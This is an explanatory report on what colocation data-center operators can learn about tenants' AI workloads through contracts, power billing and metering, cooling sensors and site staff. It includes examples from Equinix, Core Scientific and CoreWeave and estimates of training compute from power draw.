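# What colocation operators know about the workloads their tenants run

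## How colocation divides control between operator and tenant

In colocation, the company that runs a data center (the operator) rents space, power and cooling to customers (tenants) who own and run the servers they place there. Tenants include telephone carriers, banks, cloud providers and a growing number of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Because the tenant owns the machines and chooses the software, an operator can house a very large AI project without seeing the computation itself, which the industry calls the workload. Governments and researchers who want to know where developers train the most powerful AI models are interested in how much operators find out anyway. Unlike most other outsiders, an operator has staff on the site and a meter on the power supply.

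### What the operator supplies and what the tenant keeps

The operator usually provides the building, power, cooling, physical security and network connections, while the tenant brings the servers and keeps control of them, according to *Activating the Colo Model*, a guide to colocation agreements by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Core Scientific, an American operator that grew out of bitcoin mining, reports the same division in its annual filing, the *Form 10-K* for 2025. Its customers install and manage their own hardware and retain control of hardware, software and data.

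According to Equinix's *Form 10-K*, the company runs 280 data centers in 36 countries and typically builds each private cage to order for one customer. A cage has steel mesh walls and a locking door, with optional cameras and hand scanners. Equinix assigns the space based on how much power the customer has bought and how many cabinets it plans to install, so it knows both figures before any server arrives. A smaller customer can take a single locked cabinet. Equinix also sells cross connects, which are cables between two customers in the same data center, and a remote hands service called Smart Hands, in which its own technicians install and troubleshoot customers' equipment.

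Because a colocation operator does not control the servers, it has fewer ways to reduce power use in an emergency. *Greening Multi-Tenant Data Center Demand Response* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when a power grid close to a blackout asks data centers to cut their consumption. A company such as Google, which controls both the building and the servers, can switch machines off or move work elsewhere. A colocation operator can do neither, but it can start its diesel generators or pay tenants to reduce their load. The paper presents a bidding system for paying tenants, partly because the operator does not know what a given reduction would cost each of them. That cost depends on what the servers are doing and how much harm a delay would cause, which the tenant knows.

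Tenants can hand over some of this control. Equinix sells managed storage, backup and firewall services. Core Scientific deploys, monitors, troubleshoots, optimizes and maintains the machines it hosts for bitcoin miners. Such a contract lets the operator see much more of what the machines do. Large AI tenants have less need for these services because, according to Core Scientific, customers who rent whole halls commonly have the staff to manage hardware and networks themselves.

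### Retail colocation, wholesale colocation and cloud computing

In retail colocation, a customer rents cabinets or a cage in a hall shared with other tenants. Equinix has more than 10,500 customers, and none accounted for as much as a tenth of its revenue in 2025. In wholesale colocation, one customer rents a whole suite, hall or building. Core Scientific describes wholesale agreements with initial terms of ten years or more and capacity ranging from several to hundreds of megawatts per customer. There is no official boundary between the two markets, but one megawatt is a practical marker because Digital Realty, another large operator, reports leases of up to that size, together with interconnection, as a separate category. Many companies sell both types. Equinix, for example, has a separate line of sites, xScale, for the largest cloud companies.

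Retail and wholesale colocation probably give operators different kinds of knowledge. A retail operator's staff work around the equipment of many tenants every day, but each tenant is small and the operator has little reason to study any one of them. A wholesale operator has only a few customers and often designs the building around what one of them intends to install. It then hands over a space that holds only that customer's equipment.

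Cloud providers control more than colocation operators do, because they own the servers and rent out their use. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements for organizations that do not want anyone else to see their data. Cloud providers control the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the customer's own and divides a physical server among several users. Colocation operators are responsible only for power and networking and leave their customers in full control of the software. A malicious cloud employee could therefore read what a customer holds in memory, whereas a malicious colocation operator would have to attack the hardware, for instance by fitting an unauthorized device inside a server to spy on its memory. To counter that threat, the paper proposes tamper-proof cages that erase a server's memory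 when someone breaks in. A tenant would treat such an attack as a grave breach, and nothing in the ordinary running of a colocation site gives the operator a view of the software.

A cloud provider can monitor its customers' workloads even without a hypervisor. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, runs its main cluster-management service without one to save computing power, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its management software still lets both the company and its customers schedule jobs and monitor processors, network and storage in real time. This visibility comes from owning the machines, so a colocation operator does not have it.

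### Tenants with customers of their own

CoreWeave is also a tenant. At the end of 2025 it operated 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power. Almost all of that power was in buildings that it leased or licensed from other companies, and it did not control how those buildings were run. It fills them with AI accelerators, chips built for AI computation, and sells the computing capacity. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of its revenue in 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed in September 2025 to pay it up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031.

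Core Scientific runs a data center at a former bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas. CoreWeave rents the site and owns the chips. *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, identifies OpenAI as the "likely" user of the chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) also names OpenAI, and reports that CoreWeave went from a few racks in November 2025 to more than 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator) by the end of December. Core Scientific's customer is thus a company that rents out computers, and the company whose models run on them is CoreWeave's customer. There can be more companies between the operator and the user, since Microsoft also sells cloud services and could pass on capacity that it rents from CoreWeave.

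Core Scientific's contract for Denton names CoreWeave, so the operator has to learn about the final user from other sources, such as the public press coverage of the site. Where the press has reported less, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) and *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) label OpenAI's use of two other Core Scientific sites with CoreWeave chips as speculative, although they give firm-looking estimates of the power and chips at both. Core Scientific may know more than Epoch AI does.

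### Chips, training runs and electric power

AI developers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds, by repeatedly running data through the model. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The same machines can do both. CoreWeave advertises its data centers as interchangeable between training and inference, so customers can shift capacity as their needs change.

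The size of a training run is usually given as its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Because computing capacity comes in many chip models, analysts convert it to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI puts the Denton site at 253,000 H100-equivalents and 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format suited to AI work, which works out to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

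In the same estimate, Epoch AI puts Denton's IT power, meaning the power for the computing equipment without the cooling, at 262 megawatts, or about 1.04 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its figures for Marble and Dalton work out to about 0.82 and 0.88 kilowatts. These sites use newer Nvidia chips, which do more computation per watt, so a real H100 probably needs somewhat more power than those two figures suggest. One kilowatt per H100, including its share of the rest of the server, is a reasonable round number. The whole building draws more power than its servers. In 2024, Equinix's sites used an average of 1.39 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computing equipment.

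With that rule, a tenant's power allocation translates into a rough ceiling on its computing capacity. One megawatt, the top of Digital Realty's smaller category, supports about 1,000 H100s. If they trained a model for 30 days at 8-bit precision and reached 40% of their peak speed, the total would be

1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training at a higher precision would yield less computation. Power and time limit how large a training run could have been, but they don't show whether one took place.

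### Five questions about a tenant

What an operator knows about a workload is therefore several separate matters, and it helps to put them as questions:

1. Who is the tenant?
2. What equipment is installed?
3. How much power does it draw?
4. Is it training a model?
5. Is it part of a run that extends to other sites?

An operator can hardly do business without knowing who its tenant is, since it has to know whom to bill. Morgan Lewis mentions credit checks and financial reporting among the protections that operators often write into their agreements. But this information covers only the tenant, and Denton shows that the tenant may be an intermediary.

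The tenant's equipment and power needs concern the operator because it has to power and cool whatever the tenant brings. Ordinary business servers have historically needed about 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, according to Core Scientific, while AI and similar work increasingly needs 50 kilowatts or more, and many new installations exceed 100. Racks this dense often require liquid cooling, which the operator has to plan before the tenant moves in. The operator may also know how many chips the tenant has installed. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) includes the company's figure of more than 65,000 customer GPUs on its sites. The contract specifies how much power the tenant reserves. Actual draw is a separate figure, and many wholesale tenants pay for their full capacity whether they use it or not.

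Running the building does not tell a colocation operator whether a tenant is training AI models or using them to answer requests from the public. The operator supplies the same power and cooling to a rack of accelerators in either case. The difference lies in the software, which belongs to the tenant or the tenant's customer. Operators often know the broad purpose of a lease. Equinix (2026), for example, reported that AI workloads drove about 60% of its largest deals in the last quarter of 2025, so it almost certainly had some idea of what those customers planned to do. But "AI" covers both training and inference, and a customer's purpose may change after signing without any change to the equipment. An operator without access to the software would have to infer training from outward signs such as the pattern of power use.

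An operator can answer these questions out of order. If a tenant tells the operator or the press that it is training a model, the operator can answer the fourth question without reading any meters. But the operator cannot deduce the later answers from the earlier ones. Even if it knew the tenant's name, chip count and minute-by-minute power draw, all of this would still be consistent with a busy inference service.

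The fifth question is harder in a different way, because it can't be answered from within one building. In a split run, one party directs a single training run across several distant sites, and each operator sees at most its own part. A network link between the sites might be a clue, but large tenants routinely have such links. CoreWeave, for example, connects its data centers across North America and Europe with its own fiber network, which carries training traffic, copies of data and inference traffic. Some training methods also let sites work separately for long stretches and exchange updates only occasionally, which leaves less traffic to notice. If the sites belong to competing operators, someone would have to combine records that each company normally keeps to itself.

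## What colocation contracts let operators see

A colocation contract determines much of what an operator can find out about a tenant, because it governs entry to the rented space, inspection of the equipment and the information each side must give the other. Most of these contracts are private. The public ones come mainly from government bodies that disclose their suppliers' terms, companies that must file important leases with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and operators that post standard terms online. These contracts set out rights and duties, but daily practice can differ. An operator may never use its right to inspect, and its staff may notice things no clause mentions.

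### The Equinix terms that Transport for London signed

Transport for London, the public body that runs London's transport network, rents colocation space under Equinix's general terms (Equinix, 2020). Under the confidentiality clause, a customer that places equipment containing information in an Equinix building does not legally disclose that information to Equinix. Equinix therefore avoids a duty to protect the secrecy of data it has never seen, and the customer can maintain that it has kept its trade secrets to itself.

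Under the data protection clause, the parties agree that the service does not involve Equinix accessing, using or monitoring the customer's data. Customer data means anything the customer loads, stores, transmits or processes in the rented space. For an AI developer, that would include the training data, the model's parameters and its answers to users. Under the service description, Equinix also does not manage or monitor the customer's equipment, and it does not monitor cross-connect cables. The customer alone is responsible for monitoring its equipment and network traffic.

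"Monitor" has a narrow meaning here. In the same service description, Equinix agrees to watch the building's entrances continually and lists video cameras, card readers and biometric scanners among its controls. It watches people closely and leaves the machines to their owner. Because it installs each cross connect, it also knows which two parties the cable joins, even if it never looks at the traffic.

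The audit clause in Transport for London's contract with Equinix lets the customer send auditors once a year to check that Equinix runs the building as promised. They can examine the customer's own space, the common areas and Equinix's regular operating records, and a regulator with authority over the customer can take part. The clause gives Equinix no right to audit the customer's computers.

### Data processors and managed services

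Equinix concludes from its lack of access that it is neither a "data controller" nor a "data processor" for its customers' data. In European data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and help when people ask to see or delete their records. Storage counts as processing, so a company that keeps customers' files on its own disks is normally a processor, but one that only houses customers' disks has a good argument that it is not. Switch, another American operator, includes a similar disclaimer in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in March 2024.

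This disclaimer is weak evidence about what an operator knows. European regulators look at what a company does with personal data, whatever its contract calls it. The terms "controller" and "processor" also apply only to personal data. An operator could know its tenant's chip count, power use and plans to train a model without handling anyone's personal data, and so be neither. Equinix does accept that it is a controller of the names and contact details of its customers' staff.

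The terms allow the parties to agree otherwise in writing, and managed services are the obvious case. An operator that runs a customer's storage or backup keeps the customer's data on systems it administers, so it can no longer claim that the service involves no access. It would see at least how much data arrives and when, and could probably read the contents unless the customer had encrypted them. Switch sells a service that filters network traffic during attacks meant to overload a customer's connection. Switch warns that the filter may also block legitimate traffic, which implies that it sorts the traffic by some of its features, something it never has to do for a plain cable.

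Equinix limits its remote hands service to visual and physical help with hardware, without support for applications or access to data. But a customer can ask the technicians to inventory its equipment, and Equinix would then know exactly what is in the cage.

### Entry, inspection and equipment lists

A later retail agreement, which Equinix wrote for American state and local government customers, repeats the provisions on access and monitoring. It also requires the customer to keep an accurate list, in an online portal, of the people who may enter its space. The customer can use the same portal to book visits and schedule shipments. Equinix therefore has a record of who may come in and some notice of deliveries. The main text of the agreement does not require the customer to list its servers.

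Switch asks for more. Its operations team must approve a customer's power distribution equipment before installation, and the customer must supply installation documents by a deadline in its contract. At its Georgia campus, Switch also receives something close to a full equipment list from some customers through tax reporting. Customers who claim the state's sales tax exemption for data centers must report to Switch by April 1 each year all the exempt equipment they bought in the previous calendar year, and Switch can ask for invoices and receipts. If an AI company installed accelerators under the exemption, its invoices would normally give the model and quantity. The rule covers only customers who choose the exemption, and Switch collects the information for tax purposes, so its staff need not consider what the chips are for.

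Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) grants the broadest inspection rights among these contracts. Centersquare, a retail operator, may physically access the customer's space and the equipment in it, and may take any action it reasonably considers necessary to enforce the agreement. With sixty days' notice, it can also move a customer's machines to another of its data centers in the same metropolitan area.

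Another clause requires the customer to provide records, "system tools output" and access to its premises when Centersquare or an independent auditor reasonably needs them to check compliance. The output might include logs from a cluster's scheduling software, which list the jobs that ran, how long each took and how many processors it used. Centersquare could use such logs to distinguish a long training run from a service that answers requests. But the clause appears under the heading "Taxes", so a tenant could argue that it applies only to tax questions. Centersquare could reply that the wording refers to compliance with the whole agreement. The document also contains an acknowledgment that Centersquare has no access to the information that customers store or process. These provisions are compatible if Centersquare may handle a machine, and sometimes demand records about it, but cannot log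 in.

The best public example for a large AI site is the lease in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025). A subsidiary of Applied Digital, an American data center developer, rents six halls of 25 megawatts each to CoreWeave. At one kilowatt per H100, the 150 megawatts would support about 150,000 H100s. These could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, under the assumptions that gave 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one megawatt.

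SEC rules allow companies to remove terms that are not material and that they treat as private, and Applied Digital, the landlord, removed the substance of the clauses on its access and on confidentiality. The remaining text shows that its staff maintain the power distribution units and liquid cooling systems that serve the halls, and operate keycard doors and a video surveillance system. CoreWeave maintains the interior of its space and its own equipment. It can install and remove equipment without the landlord's consent if the work is customary in the industry and does not harm the building's systems. This clause would probably let CoreWeave replace one generation of chips with another, though a large change in heat or power would require the landlord's involvement.

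Datacenter leases included clauses on landlord access before the current wave of AI construction. The online contract library Law Insider reproduces an *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022) between the landlord Temple Green Data and the tenant Rhodium Renewables. Its clauses on landlord access, confidentiality and sanctions have the same headings and numbers as those in the CoreWeave lease, so the two probably share a template.

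Some tenants have less contact with the landlord's staff. According to Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, a lease can leave maintenance of the premises to the tenant, which may then use its own team or hire one operating company for several sites. Such a company might see parts of the tenant's business that no single landlord sees.

### Permitted use and export rules

Under its lease with Applied Digital, CoreWeave may use its halls to install, operate and repair computer and communications equipment, and for "general datacenter use". Training a model, serving one to the public and processing bank payments all fit this description. The lease's specific limits concern damage to the building and interference with radio, telephone and similar signals. A change from inference to training stays within the permitted use, so CoreWeave does not have to ask for consent, and Applied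 Digital has no occasion to ask about the change.

Applied Digital also promised not to take any action, without CoreWeave's consent, that would result in a law limiting the permitted use of the premises. A landlord might breach this promise if it campaigned successfully for restrictions on AI training in its buildings, so the clause gives it a reason to stay out of that debate.

Every operator here expects its customers to obey the law in some form, and export rules are the laws most relevant to AI chips. The terms that Transport for London signed with Equinix require both sides to comply with export and sanctions law. The customer must not be on an American or European Union embargo list, or be owned or controlled by anyone who is. Equinix can end the contract immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer has broken these rules. To apply the ownership test, Equinix has to learn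 about the company that signs the contract and the people behind it, but it does not have to look inside the customer's cage. The wider duty to obey export law could cover a tenant that installed chips it had no right to possess, but Equinix would need to discover the chips first.

In its lease with Applied Digital, CoreWeave declares that US sanctions do not bar American companies from dealing with it, its affiliates, its owners or its staff. The declaration does not cover CoreWeave's customers. The later Equinix agreement for state and local governments has no sanctions clause in its main text, presumably because an American public body is unlikely to be sanctioned.

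### Subletting and the tenant's customers

Rules on subletting may let an operator learn which companies are behind a tenant. Under the later retail agreement, a customer cannot sublicense any of its space without written consent, which Equinix may refuse for any reason. Equinix should therefore learn of anyone who puts machines in another customer's cage under a sublicense, at least if the customer follows the rules.

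CoreWeave generally needs consent from its landlord, Applied Digital, to sublet its halls. Its request must include the new occupant's name and address, financial statements and, if Applied Digital reasonably asks, information on ownership. But the lease has a broad exception for colocation, which lets CoreWeave's customers install and run their own equipment in the halls without Applied Digital's consent. Those customers must comply with the lease and the law, though the exception does not require CoreWeave to name them.

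Unlike subtenants, cloud customers bring no equipment of their own, so the rules on subletting probably do not apply to them. A model developer could therefore use every accelerator in a hall without the lease requiring anyone to tell the landlord the developer's name.

Other contracts do identify companies further down the chain of leases. TeraWulf, an operator that began as a bitcoin miner, published an agreement from August 2025 that describes the cloud company Fluidstack as a "sub-subtenant". A company called Brookings rents land and sublets part of it to Akela, which leases data center space to Fluidstack. Multiple layers of leases are common in property finance and can consist of related companies, so they do not by themselves hide the occupant.

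An agreement on Law Insider shows how a landlord can learn about a party beyond its tenant, Fluidstack. The agreement requires the landlord to let Google collect any property it still has in Fluidstack's space when the lease ends. It also allows for colocation agreements that may still be in force then. The landlord knows of Google's interest because Google wanted rights that only the landlord could grant. A cloud customer with no equipment to recover has less reason to contact the landlord.

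### Inspection under safety and acceptable-use clauses

Safety and acceptable-use clauses let operators intervene when a tenant causes trouble, and one could argue that this already gives them the powers they need to look into what tenants run. Under Equinix's later retail agreement, a customer whose equipment creates a hazard or interferes with the building has one hour from notice to stop the problem, propose an acceptable plan or authorize Equinix to act. If the customer does none of these, Equinix may take reasonable steps itself, including suspending service. It may end the contract after five days without action, or after more than three such incidents in a year.

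Centersquare can suspend a customer without notice if it becomes aware of a breach of the law or of activity that exposes it to liability. Switch can respond to an attempted violation of its policy with fines, suspension or by disconnecting cables, and it treats a violation by a customer's end user as the customer's own. CoreWeave has stronger protection as a wholesale tenant. Applied Digital must give CoreWeave notice and time to correct a breach before treating it as in default, and breaking most of the building rules does not count as a default.

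These powers depend on a hazard, a breach or at least a suspicion of one. Ordinary AI training is neither a hazard nor a breach, since it uses power that the tenant has paid for and produces heat that the operator has agreed to remove. If an operator opened a cage solely to find out whether its tenant was training a model, it would have trouble naming the term it was enforcing. Centersquare would have the best case because it can demand records, but it may ask only for what it reasonably needs to verify compliance, and no term in its agreement depends on whether a tenant is running training or inference. Physical inspection would not show which one the tenant was running, since the same hardware does both.

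The objection would be stronger if, for example, a new law required developers to notify a government before a large training run. Centersquare's contract requires customers to obey all laws that apply to their use of the service, so failing to notify would also breach the contract. Centersquare could then ask for records to verify that a customer had met that specific duty, without amending the contract.

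### Four meanings of "the operator does not know"

When an operator says it does not know what a tenant is running, it may mean that it is unable to look, is not allowed to, is not required to, or chooses not to. The contracts support these claims to different degrees, and which claim is accurate depends on whether the question is about hardware, software or the people behind the tenant.

In ordinary colocation, the operator cannot look at the software, because the tenant controls the logins. Switch calls this having no "logical" access, meaning access through software. The operator also cannot see traffic on a cross connect unless someone adds equipment to measure it. Under its later retail agreement, Equinix counts a cross connect as out of service when the physical cable fails, so it can meet its obligation without reading any signals. The operator can reach the hardware, however, because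 it controls the doors, and Centersquare may handle the machines.

Fewer contracts clearly forbid the operator from looking at what is on a tenant's equipment. Switch promises not to attempt to access, manage or process information on a customer's equipment without written consent. In return, the customer promises not to give Switch such access unless Switch agrees, which protects Switch from receiving data it doesn't want. Equinix describes its service as involving no access, which is less clearly a promise about future conduct. The practical difference may be small, since breaking into a customer's computer is a crime in many countries.

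The contracts give the most support to the claim that operators don't have to look at what their tenants run. Equinix makes its customers solely responsible for monitoring their equipment and traffic, and none of the published terms obliges an operator to find out what a tenant computes. Switch undertakes to investigate breaches of system or network security, but its process depends partly on complaints from outsiders. It provides contact details for reporting illegal use and may charge customers an hourly fee for responding to repeated complaints. A training run that harms nobody's network is unlikely to prompt complaints. Only a duty from outside the contract, such as a reporting law, would give the operator a reason to find out what the tenant is running.

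Contracts are least useful for determining whether operators choose not to look. Centersquare has rights it could use to learn more, and Switch can collect invoices that may identify every accelerator on its Georgia campus. Their contracts would be the same whether the companies studied this information closely or never read it.

If a government asked about hardware, an operator that chooses not to look could answer many questions from documents it already has or can demand. An operator that cannot look at the software would need the tenant's cooperation or new technical access to answer questions about it. Switch would also need written consent, unless a law overrode its promise.

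### What operators may tell others

An operator can know much that the public does not. In May 2026, the data center developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth $9.8 billion for 352 megawatts at a campus in Texas. Sriram (2026), in *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*, reported that the tenant would install computing equipment to support large-scale AI training. Hut 8 would identify the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Hut 8 therefore knew the tenant's identity and at least part of the intended workload, but it disclosed only the workload.

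Confidentiality clauses restrict what information an operator can use or pass on. Under the terms that Transport for London signed, neither side may use or disclose the other's confidential information without written consent. Confidential information includes technical information, customer information and business plans. If a tenant told Equinix in confidence about its chips, Equinix would need a basis in the contract even to analyze that information for its own purposes.

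The clause is less clear about what Equinix learns by observation. The definition refers to information "disclosed between the Parties", and what a technician sees in a rack may not count as disclosed. Equinix also classes information about the operation of its buildings, including the configuration of cables and the equipment in use, as its own confidential information. It may therefore have more freedom with its own observations than with a customer's documents, although it would probably be careful with both because its business depends on discretion.

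All the published confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires. Equinix may disclose information when a law, a court or a government body with jurisdiction requires it, but it must first take practicable steps to keep the information confidential and may not reveal more than necessary. Centersquare must also tell the customer about a government demand as soon as reasonably practical, so that the customer can contest it, unless the law forbids this notice. Switch's policy also allows it to involve the police when it suspects a crime, even without an order.

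No such exception covers an operator that only suspects its tenant of running one part of a lawful split run. The Equinix terms let the operator share confidential information with its own staff, affiliates, lawyers and accountants, but they don't list rival operators. They also allow disclosures needed to exercise its rights or perform its duties, but it has no duty to look for split runs. To compare confidential records about the same tenant, two operators with such terms would need the tenant's consent or a legal requirement. A government body with the power to demand records could ask each operator separately and combine the answers, but it would first have to know which operators to ask.

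## What bills, sensors, cables and site staff reveal

Published colocation contracts don't require operators to find out what their tenants compute, but operators create records anyway when they supply power, cooling and cables. Those records are good evidence of how much power a tenant uses, and often of what equipment it has. They give only occasional hints about whether the equipment is training a model or whether a run extends to other sites.

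### How tenants pay for power

Colocation tenants pay for power in three main ways, and each requires a different amount of measurement. The simplest is a flat monthly fee per circuit, which Lunavi's *Colocation Pricing & The Shift Toward Metered Billing* calls "per-whip" pricing, after the cable that brings power to a rack. The fee does not depend on how much power the tenant uses, so the operator needs to know only which circuits it sold to write the bill.

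Safety is another reason for the operator to watch the load. US electrical rules limit continuous use to 80% of a circuit's rated capacity, according to *Policies & Procedures* (2023), a customer guide from the North American operator Cologix. Cologix requires customers to monitor their own loads. Steadfast's *Colocation Policies* also makes a tenant with a whole circuit responsible for staying below 80%, and gives it 24 hours to correct a breach that staff notice. For customers in shared space, Steadfast checks power use when a machine first starts, with every component running, and may adjust the bill based on that single reading.

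Under reserved-capacity pricing, the tenant pays for a maximum load whether it uses it or not. Equinix's *Power Allocation, Usage and Policy Update* (2026) calls this maximum the draw cap and states it in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which are close to kilowatts for most servers. A tenant whose minimum commitment equals its full allocation pays one all-inclusive charge. Equinix still has to detect use above the cap, because it charges extra for the excess and asks the tenant to reduce its load or buy more capacity. A record of peak loads would be enough to detect this.

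For metered pricing, the operator needs only one monthly total of the energy a tenant uses, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Lunavi describes a formula, recommended by the research firm Gartner, that multiplies the meter reading by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and adds a fee for space. PUE is the ratio of all the electricity a building uses to the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Equinix uses a 12-month average of PUE to smooth out the seasons, so a tenant's monthly charge does not reflect how much energy went into cooling its equipment that month.

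Lunavi, which sells data center services, reports that operators are increasingly moving to metered power, often with a minimum charge. Equinix is moving some customers the other way, to all-inclusive charges where feasible. In April 2026 it announced a fixed-price option for cabinets in shared space whose minimum commitment is below their allocation. The billing method does not determine what Equinix measures, because it meters individual circuits at most of its sites, including circuits used by tenants who pay a fixed price.

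### The monthly bill for sixteen H100s

Suppose a tenant installs sixteen H100s that draw 16 kilowatts, including their share of the servers around them. In a 730-hour month they use

16 kW × 730 hours = 11,680 kWh,

or about 11,700 kWh. These chips would fill two of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX H100 servers. One such server can draw more than 10 kilowatts, according to Nautilus' *What Happens to Your Colo Contracts When a Tenant Upgrades*, so 16 kilowatts is a reasonable average for two servers that do not run at their peak all month. In 30 days they could perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP, under the same assumptions that gave 2 × 10²⁴ for one megawatt.

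Many other deployments would produce the same total, including these illustrative ones:

| Equipment | Power while running | Hours in the month | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s, running all month | 16 kW | 730 | 11,680 kWh |
| Thirty-two business servers at 500 watts each | 16 kW | 730 | 11,680 kWh |
| Four racks of storage and network equipment at 4 kilowatts each | 16 kW | 730 | 11,680 kWh |
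| Sixteen H100s at a higher load, switched off for the last six days | 20 kW | 584 | 11,680 kWh |

An operator learns little from the power per rack at this scale. Oracle's *Capacity Requirements*, a planning guide, allows 15 kilowatts for a standard rack of servers and network equipment and 17 kilowatts or more for a rack of GPUs or other dense equipment. A single rack at 16 kilowatts falls between the two figures. If the tenant spread its two servers across separate racks, each rack would draw about 8 kilowatts, which is ordinary for business servers.

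The monthly total shows how much power the tenant used, but not what equipment used it. Under a flat fee or an all-inclusive charge, the tenant would owe the same amount even if it never switched the servers on.

### A liquid-cooled cage of one megawatt

At one megawatt the monthly total rises to 730,000 kWh, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Ordinary servers could use as much energy, but they would need far more room. At the 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack that Core Scientific gives for business equipment, one megawatt would take 67 to 200 racks, compared with ten at 100 kilowatts per rack. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026), an article for Equinix, puts current GPU racks at more than 200 kilowatts, so five could be enough. The operator knows both the size of the cage and its power, which together narrow down the equipment considerably.

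Liquid cooling adds a second measurement, coolant flow. In direct-to-chip cooling, pipes carry coolant to metal plates on the processors. The industry expects these plates to need 1 to 1.5 liters per minute for each kilowatt, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification company. The operator therefore has to size the pipes to carry 1,000 to 1,500 liters per minute for each megawatt.

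An operator with these figures could be fairly confident that the cage held accelerators or similar high-performance machines, but not that the tenant was using them for AI. Schulz and Ye mention high-frequency trading as another use for powerful GPU clusters.

### Circuit meters

A branch circuit meter measures the electricity that passes through one breaker. It typically records current, voltage, power and accumulated energy, according to an Equinix glossary. At sites with these meters, Equinix adds up the readings to produce a monthly total for each cage. A few of its sites lack them, and Equinix's *Sustainability Tool Methodology* explains how the company fills gaps when it calculates customers' electricity use and emissions. It averages the neighboring months if it can, then tries earlier months, and finally estimates from the draw cap. If the tenant with sixteen H100s had a cap of 20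 kVA, that last method would presumably give 20 × 730.5 = 14,610 kWh, about 25% above actual use. Some energy figures in an operator's files are therefore based on the contract rather than on measured use.

Meters also differ in how often the operator stores a reading. Equinix's *Power Draw Data*, a guide to its monitoring portal, describes graphs with one point every 15 minutes for a cage, cabinet or circuit. The portal marks a circuit yellow when its draw comes within 10% of its limit and red when its draw exceeds the limit. In *Power API interval queries*, an Equinix employee posting as API_User gave the same interval for power about five years ago. Equinix's *Power APIs*, a page for software developers, also lists intervals of five minutes, one hour and one day. The five-minute option suggests that some sites have finer records, though it does not show how many.

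A circuit read every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, or 2,880 in a 30-day month. The much shorter daily summary, as defined in Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions*, lists the average draw, the highest reading of the day, the average of the daily peaks over 30 days and the total energy. A three-week run should be visible in either the readings or the summary if the machines were fairly idle before and after it.

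The 15-minute record might also help show whether the tenant is training a model. A public chatbot probably draws less power at night, when fewer people use it, while a training run can keep its chips busy around the clock. But a company that uses a finished model to process a large archive can also run at a steady load all night. Researchers who try to detect training from power use work with much more frequent readings.

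Failures may also reveal a training run. In many runs all the machines advance together, so when one goes offline, thousands of others wait and draw less power. *From the Cluster to the Circuit*, a July 2026 Equinix article by Frazão and Arnaud, cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but still spent 90% of the time on useful training. If the interruptions accounted for all the lost time, each took up about 19 minutes on average. The machines probably spent part of that time repeating lost work at full power, so the drop in power would often last less than 15 minutes. An operator that stores a reading every 15 minutes would miss many of these drops and would have little reason to look for the rest.

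Equinix may also pay less attention to power use below the cap than the amount of data suggests. Its operations engineers watch standard alerts about the building's mechanical and electrical equipment, according to Equinix's *Smart View FAQs*. Tenants can set their own alerts for power draw and temperature, but these don't notify Equinix.

### Temperature, humidity and coolant

Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so air sensors also indicate power use, but less precisely than power meters. Equinix's *Environmental Data* says the company reports the median temperature and humidity for each cooling zone, an area that shares cooling machinery and may contain several tenants' cages. Readings for one cage or cabinet exist only if someone has installed sensors there. The employee who described the 15-minute power readings said the interval for temperature and humidity is 60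 minutes. An hourly median for a whole zone reveals little about one tenant and at best confirms that a large load has appeared in part of the hall.

The portal also covers smoke and leak detection, according to Equinix's *Smart View Dashboard*. Leak alerts protect the building and neighboring tenants, but they help answer the five questions only by showing that a space has liquid in it.

Coolant sensors are more informative. Schulz and Ye describe temperature and flow sensors on the branches that serve individual racks, which both operators and customers use to see how the cooling performs. For water, the heat removed is roughly

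heat in kW ≈ 0.07 × flow in liters per minute × temperature rise in °C.

Cooling water that flows at 1,000 liters per minute and warms by about 14°C carries away one megawatt of heat. An operator with access to the flow and temperature sensors therefore has a second way to measure the power used by the tenant's racks, though it misses heat that escapes into the air.

Sensor ownership depends on where the operator's responsibility ends. The operator Csquare supplies water at one tap and takes it back at another, and the customer or its partner manages everything in between, according to Csquare's *Liquid Cooling Overview* (2025). Csquare could therefore measure the total heat from a tenant's system without seeing how much comes from each rack. Equinix lets customers bring their own coolant distribution unit, which transfers heat from the servers' loop to the building's. This can put the boundary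 in a similar place.

The Uptime Institute notes that large AI training clusters can change their heat output so suddenly that cooling equipment struggles to keep up. Staff who manage cooling may notice this before anyone studies a power graph. This is one of the few ways routine facility work could draw attention to training, and it applies mainly to large clusters. Staff would still need to rule out other causes, such as a tenant restarting its servers.

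### Approvals for cooling, cabinets and floor loads

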